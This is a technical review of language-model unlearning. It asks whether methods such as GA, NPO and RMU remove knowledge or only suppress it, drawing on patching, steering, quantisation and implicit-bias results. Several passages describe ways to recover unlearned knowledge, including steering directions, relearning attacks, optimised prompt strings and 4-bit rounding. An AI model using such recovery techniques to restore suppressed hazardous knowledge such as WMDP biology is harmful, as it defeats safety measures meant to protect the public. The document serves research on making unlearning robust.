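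The drop in similarity in late layers is almost inevitable, because if the unembedding matrix barely changes, the final hidden state has to change for the model to refuse a question it used to answer. The high similarity in earlier layers is more informative, but cosine similarity in these models is high even between unrelated questions, so it can hide changes that matter. Chinese was an exception, with a marked shift around layers 8 to 18. Xiang and colleagues caution that similar hidden states don't prove that the model still retrieves the same facts.

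Their steering experiment is stronger evidence that it can. They made the fine-tuned model unlearn a different group of authors and recorded how this shifted its hidden states on questions about that group. The average shift at each layer gave them a direction, which they subtracted from the hidden states of the model that had unlearned the original two authors. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, with no further training. Random directions of the same size recovered much less.

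The steering direction came from questions about other authors, so it couldn't supply the missing biographies, and the answers had to come from the unlearned model's own weights. The recovery figures are upper bounds because Xiang and colleagues tuned the intervention's strength and layers on the forget set. Steering also worked in Gemma, where the best English recovery was 56% after GA and 69% after NPO. These results cover small forget sets and facts learned in fine-tuning, so they may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

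Unlearning in one language also weakened answers in others. A version of Qwen that had learned the biographies in Turkish scored 99 out of 100 on the forget questions in Turkish and only 11 in English. Unlearning the biographies in English still lowered the Turkish score by 55 points. If unlearning had changed only the late layers' ability to produce English words, the Turkish score should not have dropped. One plausible explanation is that the late layers respond to a representation of the question that the languages share, and that unlearning changes this response but leaves the representation mostly unchanged.

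### Looking for suppressed knowledge in activation geometry

The methods above compare an unlearned model with the model it came from, but Peleg and colleagues tried to detect suppressed knowledge from the unlearned model alone. For each question about a concept, they made a copy with invented names in place of the real ones, then subtracted the copy's hidden state from the real question's. They reasoned that these differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the concept, and scatter if it doesn't.

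In ten unmodified language models, the differences scattered more for TOFU's invented authors, which the models had never seen, than for Harry Potter. But the Harry Potter questions are about the same few characters, while a random sample of 100 TOFU questions covers dozens of authors, each with a different name to replace. The TOFU differences might therefore scatter even in a model that knew all the biographies. Star Wars, which Peleg and colleagues added as another known topic, has the same advantage of a small cast.

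They then applied GA, DPO, NPO, NPO with a KL term, and RMU to three models and three concepts. On Llama 3 8B, GA reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the forget text to zero but hardly changed the geometry. This agrees with the patching results, since an output-based loss changed what the model wrote without much changing its representation of the concept.

It is less clear whether the geometry predicts recovery. Models with more scattered differences recovered less when the prompt included five example questions with answers (a rank correlation of −0.51). Under attacks that steer activations or add an optimised string to the prompt, models with more scatter by other measures recovered more. Only the result for example questions held up both when Peleg and colleagues corrected for multiple tests and when they left out one run at a time. But the examples improved accuracy very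 little for any unlearning method, so this correlation concerns small differences.

The strongest layer-by-layer correlations were at layer 28 for example questions and layer 29 for optimised text. They seem to be limited evidence that unlearning acts in late layers, because they come from only 15 and 11 runs respectively and from a search across many layers and measures. In models that had unlearned nothing, the geometry also separated known from unknown concepts best at about 80% to 88% of the network's depth. The late peak may therefore show where knowledge of a concept is easiest to detect, regardless of what unlearning did to it.

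### RMU suppresses knowledge without changing late weights

RMU changes an earlier part of the network. Peleg and colleagues applied its loss to the hidden states at layer 7 of 32-layer Llama models. This loss doesn't depend on any weight above layer 7, so the gradient for every later layer is exactly zero. The weight changes that make the model stop answering must therefore be in the lowest quarter of the network. RMU shifted the geometry more noticeably than GA or DPO did, but didn't erase it.

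Relearning attacks by McKinney and colleagues and by Deeb and Roger showed that RMU's effect is also easy to reverse, so suppression doesn't require a change near the output. Losses like GA and DPO, which depend only on output probabilities, may typically act near the output, but the reason the knowledge survives must be more general.

RMU also shows how patching could mislead. RMU training disrupts the hidden states much earlier in the model, so the last feed-forward blocks compute different coefficients from the original model's. Copying the original coefficients into the last layers would probably restore much of the output, even though no weight in those layers had changed. Hong and colleagues didn't test RMU, so this is a prediction based on how the experiment works.

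### What patching can prove about storage

The patching study is good evidence that gradient difference and DPO change the output mainly through the late coefficients, but it doesn't identify which weights change those coefficients. A coefficient depends on the keys in its own block and on the hidden state, which every earlier layer helps build. Training might have altered the late keys, or it might have slightly shifted the hidden state in the early layers, causing a large change in the late blocks. The large gradients that Wang and colleagues saw in the shallow layers of Llama 2 are compatible with either explanation. The high early similarity in Xiang and colleagues' models makes late weight changes more likely in their setting, but doesn't rule out a small early cause.

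A direct test would restore only the original keys in the last few blocks of the unlearned model. Hong and colleagues restored weights only for the value vectors. For the coefficients, they copied activations, which depend on both the keys and all the layers below.

Copied activations come from a model that knows the answer, so a recovery score can be high even if unlearning removed the knowledge. Suppose unlearning had removed a fact from the middle layers but left the late value vectors unchanged. The late coefficients copied from the original model would still reflect the fact, and they could make the unlearned model write the answer through its intact value vectors. To show that the knowledge is still there, a test has to avoid supplying it. Deeb and Roger did this by testing on held-out facts, and Xiang and colleagues did it by steering with a direction from other authors.

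Intact value vectors don't prove that the knowledge remains, because the same value vector can contribute to many answers. A model's knowledge of who wrote a book may depend as much on which hidden states activate a vector as on the vector itself. If so, changing the keys that control this activation could remove the fact without changing any value vector, and a test based only on value vectors would wrongly count the removal as suppression.

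Hong and colleagues suggest that training changes the late-layer coefficients because this lets the model adapt faster than rewriting the knowledge in its feed-forward weights would. They consider this likely but don't test it. The explanation holds only if lowering a coefficient takes a smaller change to the weights than altering the knowledge does.

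## How small a weight change is enough to suppress an answer?

We can work out the smallest weight edit that stops a model from giving an answer, using round numbers chosen for illustration. The result is a lower limit on the change that suppression needs, and it doesn't show that training finds this edit.

### The shortest edit to the unembedding matrix

The logit of a token $y$ is the dot product $u_y\cdot h$, where $u_y$ is that token's row of the unembedding matrix $U$ and $h$ is the final hidden state. If the row changes by $d$, the logit changes by $d\cdot h$, which is never larger than $\lVert d\rVert\lVert h\rVert$. To lower the logit by $m$, the row must therefore move by at least $m/\lVert h\rVert$. It moves by exactly that much if the change points directly against $h$, so the shortest edit is

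$$\Delta U=-\frac{m}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,e_y h^{\top},\qquad \lVert\Delta U\rVert=\frac{m}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The edit has rank one, and its norm is 0.2 when $m=10$ and $\lVert h\rVert=50$. Lowering the answer's logit by 10 divides its odds by about 22,000, which takes a probability of 0.95 down to about 0.0009.

The unembedding matrix of Llama 2 7B has 131 million entries. If a typical entry were 0.01, the norm of the matrix would be about 114, and an edit with norm 0.2 would leave its cosine similarity to the original above 0.99999. An edit that suppresses an answer could therefore leave the matrix looking as unchanged as it did in Hong and colleagues' runs, although their patching results suggest that the change to the matrix had little effect there.

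### One edit for many questions

A forget set has many questions, and the edit has to work at the hidden state of each one. Suppose $n$ questions share the same answer token, their hidden states all have length $\lVert h\rVert$, and every pair of states has cosine similarity $c$. The shortest edit then points against the sum of the states, and its norm is

$$\frac{m}{\lVert h\rVert}\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}}$$

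For 1,000 questions the norm is 6.3 if the states are unrelated ($c=0$), but only 0.28 if $c=0.5$. With $c=0.5$, adding more questions barely increases the norm, which never exceeds $1/\sqrt{c}$ times the norm for a single question. The weight change can stay small because the hidden states share directions.

Real questions have different answers, and each answer token has its own row, so lowering 1,000 different answers one by one would take a weight change of 6.3, however similar the states were. But raising one wrong token by 10 in every forget context can also stop the model from giving any of these answers, as long as that token doesn't start too far behind them. This edit again takes a weight change of only 0.28. Training a model to refuse may work this way, since the model only has to favour the opening words of a refusal whenever a question resembles the forget set.

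### Sparing the retain set

The one-answer edit also affects contexts with similar hidden states. If another hidden state has the same length as $h$ and a cosine of 0.8 to it, the edit lowers the same token's logit by 8 there. This does harm if the token is the right answer in that context, as "1948" might be for a question about a different event.

An edit can avoid the damage by using only the part of $h$ orthogonal to the other state. Protecting one state that has a cosine of 0.8 with $h$ raises the edit's norm from 0.2 to 0.33. The required norm grows as the retain set covers more directions. If only a twentieth of $h$'s length lay outside the directions that retain text uses, the edit would need a norm of 4.

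A feed-forward block avoids this problem because its coefficients depend on the context. If a coefficient is active only on forget text, changing its key or value vector does not change the output on other text. A retain loss should therefore favour edits in a late feed-forward block over edits to the unembedding matrix. This is an inference from the calculation. Hong and colleagues' results are consistent with it but do not test it.

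The same kind of calculation suggests why the change would fall on the key. Take the earlier example, in which a coefficient of 4 multiplies a value vector that adds 2 to the answer's logit per unit. Training can lower the logit by 7 in either of two ways:

- Lowering the coefficient from 4 to 0.5 through its key takes a change of $3.5/50=0.07$, because the key multiplies a hidden state of length 50.
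- Leaving the coefficient at 4 and weakening the value vector takes a change of 1.75, if the answer's row of the unembedding matrix has length 1.

The change to the key is 25 times smaller. In general, the ratio depends on the coefficient, the length of the hidden state and how strongly the value vector pushes towards the answer. These quantities also set the gradient norms of keys and value vectors, so a plain gradient step would change the key 25 times as much as the value vector. With a short hidden state or a very large coefficient, the value vector could need the smaller change. None of these lengths was measured in a real model.

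### Rounding the weights to 4 bits

Most evidence about the size of real unlearning updates comes from quantisation, which saves memory by rounding each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Rounding adds no information about the forget set, so if an answer returns after rounding, the weights must still have held it.

In the simplest scheme, a weight $w$ becomes the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

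$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits. For weights between −0.4 and 0.4, a range of 0.8, the step is 0.05 with 4 bits and about 0.003 with 8 bits. If the weights are spread evenly within each rounding interval, a change of 0.001 moves a weight across a boundary about 2% of the time with 4 bits and 32% of the time with 8 bits. The other weights round to the same value as before unlearning.

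*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) was the first paper to report how quantization affects unlearned language models. It used GA and NPO, with and without a retain term, to unlearn the news articles and Harry Potter books of MUSE. With a retain term, the unlearned models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and this rose to 83% when their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. Two other 4-bit schemes, GPTQ and AWQ, gave results similar to simple rounding.

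The pattern is clearest for the books. MUSE scores verbatim memory from 0 to 100 by how much the model's continuation of a passage overlaps with the real text. GA with a KL term lowered this score to 13.0, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 75.6, compared with 85.3 for the rounded original model. A model retrained without the books scored 14.3 before rounding and 13.6 after. Rounding also raised the unlearned model's score on retained knowledge from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the rounded original's 50.5. It therefore reversed nearly all the effects of unlearning, including the loss of retained knowledge.

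*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) compared the weights of Llama 2 7B before and after unlearning the MUSE news articles with gradient difference. The average change per weight was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. With a separate rounding step for each weight matrix, 99.94% of the weights rounded to the same 4-bit value as before. In the paper's benchmark runs, gradient difference cut the score on retained knowledge from 53.9 to 0.7, and 4-bit rounding restored it to 49.0. So tiny changes to individual weights were enough to ruin the model's answers.

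Gradient difference still moved the weights much farther than the shortest edit would, at least if hidden states are similar to those in the example. If the 17% of weights that moved all moved equally, which gives the shortest distance consistent with the averages, the total weight distance would be about 6. That is 20 to 30 times the illustrative figures of 0.2 and 0.28.

### Why 8-bit rounding keeps the forgetting

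Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain the recovery by saying that a weight change must exceed the rounding step to survive, which is stricter than the arithmetic requires. In the example with a range of 0.8, the 2% of weights that cross a 4-bit boundary each jump by 0.05, so the average change after rounding is still 0.001. But rounding makes the update very noisy. The typical deviation per weight is about 0.007 with 4 bits, seven times the average change, and about 0.0015 with 8 bits.

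This would reconcile two results. In Mishra and Mehreen's model, 99% of the weights also rounded with 8 bits to the same value before and after unlearning, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that unlearning survived in 8-bit models. The other 1% of weights can preserve the update's effect if the noise averages out across them. Whether this happens with 4 bits presumably depends on how the update is spread across the weights and on the rounding scheme.

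The step size depends heavily on the quantization scheme. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, studied Llama 3.1 8B with NF4, a common 4-bit format that scales each small group of weights separately and spaces its levels unevenly. They put its smallest gap at about 0.00084, some 60 times smaller than the step of 0.05. The updates in their unlearned models were still 47 to 828 times smaller than that gap. Quantization raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions only modestly, by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

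Sadhu and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable when training changes every weight. If the retain loss may rise by at most $\epsilon$, and $k$ weights share the change equally, each can move by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{k\,\bar F}}$$

where $\bar F$ is the average squared gradient per weight on retain text. They take $\bar F$ to be about 1, which gives a limit of 0.0000022 for 8 billion weights. But that value would mean a gradient norm of about 90,000 for the whole model, while the largest forget gradient in the layer-by-layer measurements of Llama 2 had a norm of about 600. The two quantities aren't defined identically, but the gap suggests that the real limit is far looser. The measured updates are better evidence than the bound.

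### How general is the recovery?

Later experiments on MUSE only partly match the earlier results. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues ran the same six combinations of GA and NPO on Llama 2 7B in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026). *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports further runs with more methods. The table shows verbatim scores on the Harry Potter books before and after 4-bit rounding.

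| Model | Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Abitante and colleagues | *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 99.7 → 94.8 | 99.7 → 94.0 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 → 13.6 | — | 14.5 → 14.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 → 17.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| NPO with a KL term | 12.4 → 70.9 | 51.4 → 38.7 | 0.0 → 49.2 |

In Abitante and colleagues' runs, no fully fine-tuned model regained more than 1.4 points on any forget score. Several of these models had forgotten little, so they had little to recover. That doesn't explain the result for gradient difference on the books, where the verbatim score was zero and stayed there. Differences in learning rate or the weight of the retain term could explain why the same objective gave different results.

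*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that models unlearned on the MUSE news articles keep about 13% of the original's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after 4-bit rounding. This is not a replication of the 2024 study, since the baseline scores in the two papers are identical. The two percentages match the average verbatim score of the four methods with a retain term, divided by the original model's score. Rounding alone lowers the original model to 59% on this measure, so 54% is close to complete recovery.

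On questions about the articles, the same scores are 54% before rounding and 81% after. A model retrained without the articles gets 52%, so unlearning had brought the score to about the right level before rounding reversed it.

### Short distances and steep slopes

Wang, Deng and colleagues attribute the recovery to sharp minima. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply when the weights move a little way from it. Rounding moves the weights by a small amount $\Delta W$, which changes the loss by approximately

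$$g^{\top}\Delta W+\tfrac12\,\Delta W^{\top}H\,\Delta W$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the unlearned weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In a plot of the loss along two random directions, their forget loss rose much more steeply than their retain loss. Two directions are a small sample of a space with billions of dimensions, so the plot is only an illustration.

Rounding returns the model to the original model's scores on both sets, which suggests that the rounded weights are close to the rounded original. Sharpness alone doesn't explain why retained knowledge recovers, because we would expect general performance to get worse if rounding only knocked the model out of a narrow minimum.

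The two explanations are linked, because suppressing an answer over a short distance requires a steep slope. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, give a bound for this. Suppose unlearning raises the prediction loss on the forget set by $M$ while moving the weights a distance of at most $\rho$. The norm of the loss gradient at the unlearned weights is then at least

$$\frac{M}{\rho}-s\rho$$

where $s$ limits how fast the gradient can change from place to place. In the one-answer example, the loss rises by about 7 over a distance of 0.2, an average slope of 35. The bound says nothing if $s$ is so large that the second term outweighs the first.

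A steep slope also speeds up relearning, so fine-tuning should easily reverse an edit that suppresses an answer with a small weight change, even if the edit persists after the weights are rounded.

### Forgetting that survives rounding

The obvious remedy is to make larger weight changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate from a typical peak of 0.00001 to between 0.00005 and 0.0002, and trained only the modules with the largest forget gradients. On the books data, this held the verbatim score of NPO with a KL term to 16.1 after 4-bit rounding, compared with 70.9 without these adjustments. The side effects varied by method, and with gradient difference the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

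Abitante and colleagues trained LoRA adapters at learning rates of 0.0001 or more and merged them into the weights before rounding. For GA with a KL term on the books, this reduced the score on questions about the text from 34.6 to zero, where it stayed after rounding to 4 bits. Retained knowledge was slightly better than with full fine-tuning. But on the news articles, NPO left more verbatim memory with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, both before and after rounding.

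Mishra and Mehreen instead added a penalty that requires the logits on forget text to differ from the original model's by at least 0.5. They reasoned that this gap would force the weights across rounding boundaries. It need not, because by the minimum-norm calculation a weight change of 0.01 can move a logit by 0.5 when $\lVert h\rVert=50$. In their results, the best 4-bit verbatim score was 24.2 with the penalty and 24.4 without it.

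Khan and Sohel simulated 4-bit rounding in the forget loss while training LoRA adapters on Llama 3 8B. Forget accuracy on TOFU stayed near 0.04 after rounding, but retain accuracy was 0.045, compared with 0.52 under plain GA, so the model had lost the retained facts too. Their simulation is also doubtful, because at 8 bits it gives an accuracy of exactly zero even for methods that had forgotten nothing at full precision. When they merged the adapters and applied real 4-bit rounding, they found no recovery for the ordinary methods.

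Wang, Deng and colleagues applied rounding noise during training to about 0.1% of the weights, choosing those with much higher curvature on the forget loss than on the retain loss. They trained only the layers whose forget gradients were large relative to their retain gradients. For gradient ascent with a KL term on the news articles, the score on questions about the text after 4-bit quantization fell from 50.9 to 33.0, about the level of a retrained model. The score on retained knowledge also fell, from 45.8 to 38.9.

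Sadhu and colleagues enforce a minimum change per weight. They train ten feed-forward layers chosen by causal attribution, then enlarge any weight change smaller than the smallest gap between NF4 levels to match that gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the forgotten WMDP questions fell by a further 0.04 after rounding, and the general knowledge score stayed within 0.03 of the original model's. Their claim that this guarantees the unlearning survives rounding is too strong, because NF4's levels are unevenly spaced and a change the size of the smallest gap is not always enough to move a weight to a new level where the gaps are wider.

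An unlearning update can survive quantisation and still only suppress the knowledge. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, an RMU model's verbatim score on the books fell from 11.1 to 8.4 after 4-bit rounding, so rounding did not bring the memorised text back, but relearning attacks easily reverse RMU.

### How far would removal have to move the weights?

Removing an answer from a model also stops the model from giving it, so the smallest weight change that removes an answer must be at least as large as the smallest one that suppresses it. The size of any difference has to be measured, but none of these quantisation studies measures how far the weights must move for removal. The comparison behind Hong and colleagues' explanation is therefore incomplete. The calculation for keys and value vectors doesn't provide that measurement, because weakening one value vector may not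 remove a fact that the model also stores elsewhere.

The distance to a model retrained without the text would give only an upper limit on the weight change needed to remove the knowledge. Retraining from a different random start can produce very different weights that compute much the same function, so weights without the knowledge may exist much closer to the original. A better measurement would cap the weight distance at several values, search within each cap for weights that resist relearning, and test them on held-out facts as Deeb and Roger did.

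A large gap between the two distances would explain suppression only if gradient descent tends to end near its starting point. That tendency needs separate evidence, because the update that Mishra and Mehreen measured was small per weight but its total length was far greater than the illustrative minimum.

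## Does gradient descent favour small and low-rank changes by itself?

Gradient descent provably ends at the solution nearest its starting point when the model is linear and has more weights than training examples. Unlearning a language model differs from this case in the loss, the network and usually the optimiser, and each difference weakens the guarantee.

### The solution nearest the start

A linear model with weights $w$ predicts $w\cdot x_n$ for an example $x_n$. If it has more weights than examples, infinitely many weight settings usually fit every target exactly. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a short argument that gradient descent reaches the one nearest to the starting weights. The argument assumes that the loss is at its minimum only when the prediction equals the target, as with squared error, and that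 training converges to an exact fit $w_\infty$.

1. The gradient is a weighted sum of the example vectors $x_n$, so the total change $w_\infty-w_0$ is also such a sum.
2. Any other exact fit $w'$ makes the same predictions as $w_\infty$. The difference $w'-w_\infty$ is therefore orthogonal to every $x_n$, and so to $w_\infty-w_0$.
3. By Pythagoras' theorem, $w'$ is farther from the start than $w_\infty$ is:

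$$\lVert w'-w_0\rVert^2=\lVert w'-w_\infty\rVert^2+\lVert w_\infty-w_0\rVert^2$$

The step size and the random choice of batches don't affect which solution this is. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023) traces this result to work from 1996.

Editing the unembedding matrix is one example of gradient descent favouring small changes. If the hidden states stay fixed and each question has a target logit, the problem is linear, and gradient descent from the original matrix would find the smallest edit that reaches the targets, which is the edit of norm 0.2 that suppresses one answer.

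But the nearest solution can also remove knowledge. Suppose a model has two weights that start at zero, and it learns one fact from two phrasings of a question. The phrasings have inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ and targets 4 and 3, so the only exact fit is $w=(3,1)$. Unlearning then changes the target for the first phrasing to 0, and the nearest solution to $(3,1)$ is $(1,-1)$. The second phrasing now gives 1, while an untrained model gives 0, so part of the fact remains. If the forget set includes both phrasings, the nearest solution is $(0,0)$, which removes the fact.

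The same holds for any linear model. Suppose unlearning trains on all the original examples, and the target for each forget example is the prediction of a model retrained from the same initial weights without the forget set. The unlearned and retrained weights both differ from the initial weights by a weighted sum of example vectors. Only one such set of weights fits all the targets, so the two models are identical.

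A preference for the nearest solution therefore doesn't imply suppression. In the linear case, knowledge survives because the forget set misses some of the text that taught it, or because the targets are wrong. Lee and colleagues came close to the ideal conditions when they trained a model to copy an oracle's outputs on both languages. The model still relearned Korean quickly, possibly because the network was not linear.

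### Fine-tuning as a nearly linear problem

If the weights move only a little, a network's output is approximately linear in the change:

$$f(\theta,x)\approx f(\theta_0,x)+\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The same proof works with the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x_n)$ in place of the example vectors. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel argument, after the table of dot products between these gradients. *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity* (2023), which is about learning in the brain, uses the same approximation and reports experiments in which its predictions held for fine-tuned deep networks. The approximation fails if the gradients change much during training, and nobody seems to have checked whether they do in language model unlearning.

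Where gradient descent does favour small changes, this also affects relearning. Suppose unlearning moved the weights a distance $D$. The original weights give all the forgotten answers, so they solve the relearning problem, and the nearest solution is at most $D$ away. This argument covers only attacks that train on the forget set itself, so it doesn't explain why Deeb and Roger recovered facts that their attack didn't train on.

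The theory also predicts that fine-tuning on the retain set alone leaves the weights unchanged, because the original weights already fit that set and so are the nearest solution. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear regression, where the loss on the forget set stays at exactly zero even when the forget and retain sets share features. On CIFAR-10 images, fine-tuning scored 8% on the paper's measure of unlearning, compared with 100% for retraining. *SIFU* (2022) gives an earlier example in linear regression where no amount of fine-tuning produces the same model as retraining.

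Adding gradient ascent doesn't help if the model fits its training data exactly, because the loss gradients are then all zero. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves that any update built from these gradients leaves the weights unchanged, apart from random noise that some methods add. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, never quite reaches an exact fit, so gradient ascent on a language model starts slowly rather than not at all.

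Block and colleagues propose a different target, the simplest weights that fit the retain set, such as those with the smallest norm. The norm measures distance from zero, not from $\theta_0$. For a linear model that started training at zero, the smallest-norm fit is the retrained model. They tested an algorithm based on this idea on a small network that had learned a sine curve along with some false points. The table shows the median, over 20 trials, of the largest error relative to the true curve.

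| Method | 10 passes | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the false points | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| Fine-tuning on the true points | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on the weights' norm | 3.38 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Block and colleagues' method | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

Fine-tuning had difficulty moving the network away from the original solution, as the theory predicts, while gradient ascent worsened the fit even far from the false points. The network is tiny and has one input, so the experiment illustrates the argument but is poor evidence about language models.

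### Losses that have no minimum

The nearest-solution proof needs a loss that reaches its minimum at finite weights, and most unlearning losses don't. Ordinary classification has the same problem when some weights classify every example correctly. Doubling those weights makes the model more confident and lowers the cross-entropy loss further, so the loss falls towards zero without reaching it.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that in this case the weights of a linear classifier grow without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The paper also proves that their direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, which leaves the largest gap between the decision boundary and the closest examples. This direction depends on the data and not on the starting weights, whose influence vanishes as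 the norm grows. So if a run continues long enough, this result applies instead of the nearest-solution result.

NPO fits this theory surprisingly well. Write $m=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the drop in the forget text's log-probability since the start. The NPO loss for one text is then

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{-\beta m}\right)$$

which is the logistic loss, the standard loss for two-class problems, with $m$ as the margin. Once an answer has become unlikely, $m$ grows about as fast as the gap between its logit and the best competitor's. If training changed only the unembedding matrix, we would expect a very long NPO run to forget its starting point and settle into a maximum-margin direction. No one appears to have proved this for NPO.

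Unlearning runs are far too short to get close to the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to it typically shrinks only as $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves it. After tens or hundreds of steps, the weights should still depend heavily on where they began.

GA doesn't fit either theory. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the maximum-margin result requires the slope of the loss to shrink faster than polynomially as the margin grows. The gradient of the GA loss at the logits doesn't die away, so every forget example keeps pushing the weights with about the same force. In a linear model whose forget examples have similar hidden states, the weights then move steadily against the sum of those states, and harder examples have no extra influence.

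Garg and colleagues also prove that the last layer's divergence under gradient ascent extends to the earlier layers. Gradient ascent has no finite solution, so there is no nearest one for training to reach. Adding a retain loss doesn't change this, because the retain loss can't fall below zero, whereas the forget term can fall without limit.

What keeps a GA run close to the original model is that someone stops it. A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert$ and, to first order, lowers the loss by $\eta\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2$. Summing over $T$ steps and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

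$$\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert\le\sqrt{\eta\,T\,(\mathcal{L}_0-\mathcal{L}_T)}$$

If the loss falls by 4.5 over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, the weights can't have moved more than about 0.21. This holds for any loss and any network, as long as the steps are small. A short run therefore can't move the weights far, but it may not have taken the shortest route.

### Adam measures distance differently

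Most unlearning runs on language models use Adam or AdamW, and these results don't carry over. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam change the implicit bias. Since Adam's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, a model with 7 billion weights and a learning rate of 0.00001 moves a total distance of

$$0.00001\times\sqrt{7\times10^{9}}\approx 0.84$$

One step is thus about four times as long as the illustrative edit that suppresses an answer. This may partly explain why the update Mishra and Mehreen measured was so much longer than the minimum.

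Steps that change every weight by the same amount favour changes whose largest entry is small. Suppose the output for the input $(10,1)$ must fall by 11. The change with the smallest Euclidean norm is about $(-1.09,-0.11)$, with norm 1.09. An Adam-like step changes the weights by $(-1,-1)$, with norm 1.41. The second weight barely affects this output but moves as far as the first, so predictions that rely on it will change more than they needed to.

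The theory doesn't identify which solution a run with Adam will reach, so it may not be the one whose largest weight change is smallest. Gunasekar and colleagues found that, for squared error, steepest descent under a general norm doesn't always reach the solution nearest in that norm, even with infinitesimal steps. For logistic-type losses, the norm does determine the final direction of steepest descent, but the result of AdaGrad, an adaptive method related to Adam, still depends on its initial conditions and step size.

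AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This weight decay pulls the model towards zero rather than towards $\theta_0$, which resembles the preference for small weights that Block and colleagues describe. But the pull is weak over a short run. With a decay coefficient of 0.01, a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 shrink the weights by 0.01%. If a typical weight is 0.01, the whole model has a norm of about 840, and decay moves it by 0.08. A penalty on the distance from $\theta_0$ would be a different method, which a developer would have to add.

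### Two separate reasons to expect low rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. In a well-known line of theory, gradient descent tends towards low-rank solutions, but only if the model is a product of matrices that start close to zero. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), gradient descent trained a factor $U$ so that $UU^{\top}$ matched a set of measurements too small to determine the full matrix. The solutions had a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to be small when the rank is low). The paper argues that the solution approaches the smallest possible nuclear norm as the starting values and the steps shrink to zero. According to *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024), the 2017 paper's proof covers only measurement matrices that commute.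 *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) found that products of matrices had a stronger bias towards low rank than minimising the nuclear norm would explain.

A model with two factors shows why the starting values matter. Suppose the strength $s$ of one pattern in the matrix is the product of two equal weights, and its target is $\sigma$. Under squared error and very small steps, it changes at the rate

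$$\frac{ds}{dt}=2s\,(\sigma-s)$$

Growth is proportional to $s$, so a pattern that starts near zero stays there for a long time, and stronger patterns grow first. Take two patterns with targets 4 and 1 that both start at 0.0001. When the stronger one is halfway to its target, the weaker has reached only about 0.0014, so the matrix has almost exactly rank one. If both start at 0.5, the weaker is at 0.62 when the stronger is halfway, and both reach their targets at roughly the same time.

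Pretrained weights are like the start at 0.5. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) shows that the scale of the starting weights decides which theory applies. Large weights lead to nearly linear behaviour, in which gradient descent stays close to its start, and small ones lead to the other kind of bias. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) likewise stresses that small starting values are particularly important for low rank. For classification, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) adds that the length of training matters too, since infinitely long training leaves the nearly linear regime even from a large start. The theory also concerns the rank of the whole matrix, rather than the rank of a change to a full-rank pretrained matrix.

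The change from a plain gradient step has rank at most the number of tokens in the batch, because each token contributes only a rank-one term $\delta_t b_t^{\top}$ to the gradient. For four texts of 256 tokens, that limit is 1,024. The limit on the total change grows with each step, and after four such batches it reaches 4,096, the full width of the hidden states in Llama 2 7B, so it no longer restricts the rank.

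The gradient may still be close to a matrix of much lower rank if tokens resemble one another. Suppose the inputs $b_t$ all have length 1 and cosine similarity 0.3 to each other, and the same is true of the signals $\delta_t$. A rank-one matrix then accounts for 99% of the gradient's squared norm over 1,024 tokens. If the signals are instead unrelated to one another, the best rank-one matrix accounts for only about 30%. How close the gradient is to low rank therefore depends on how much the forget texts have in common, and gradient descent itself adds no preference for low rank.

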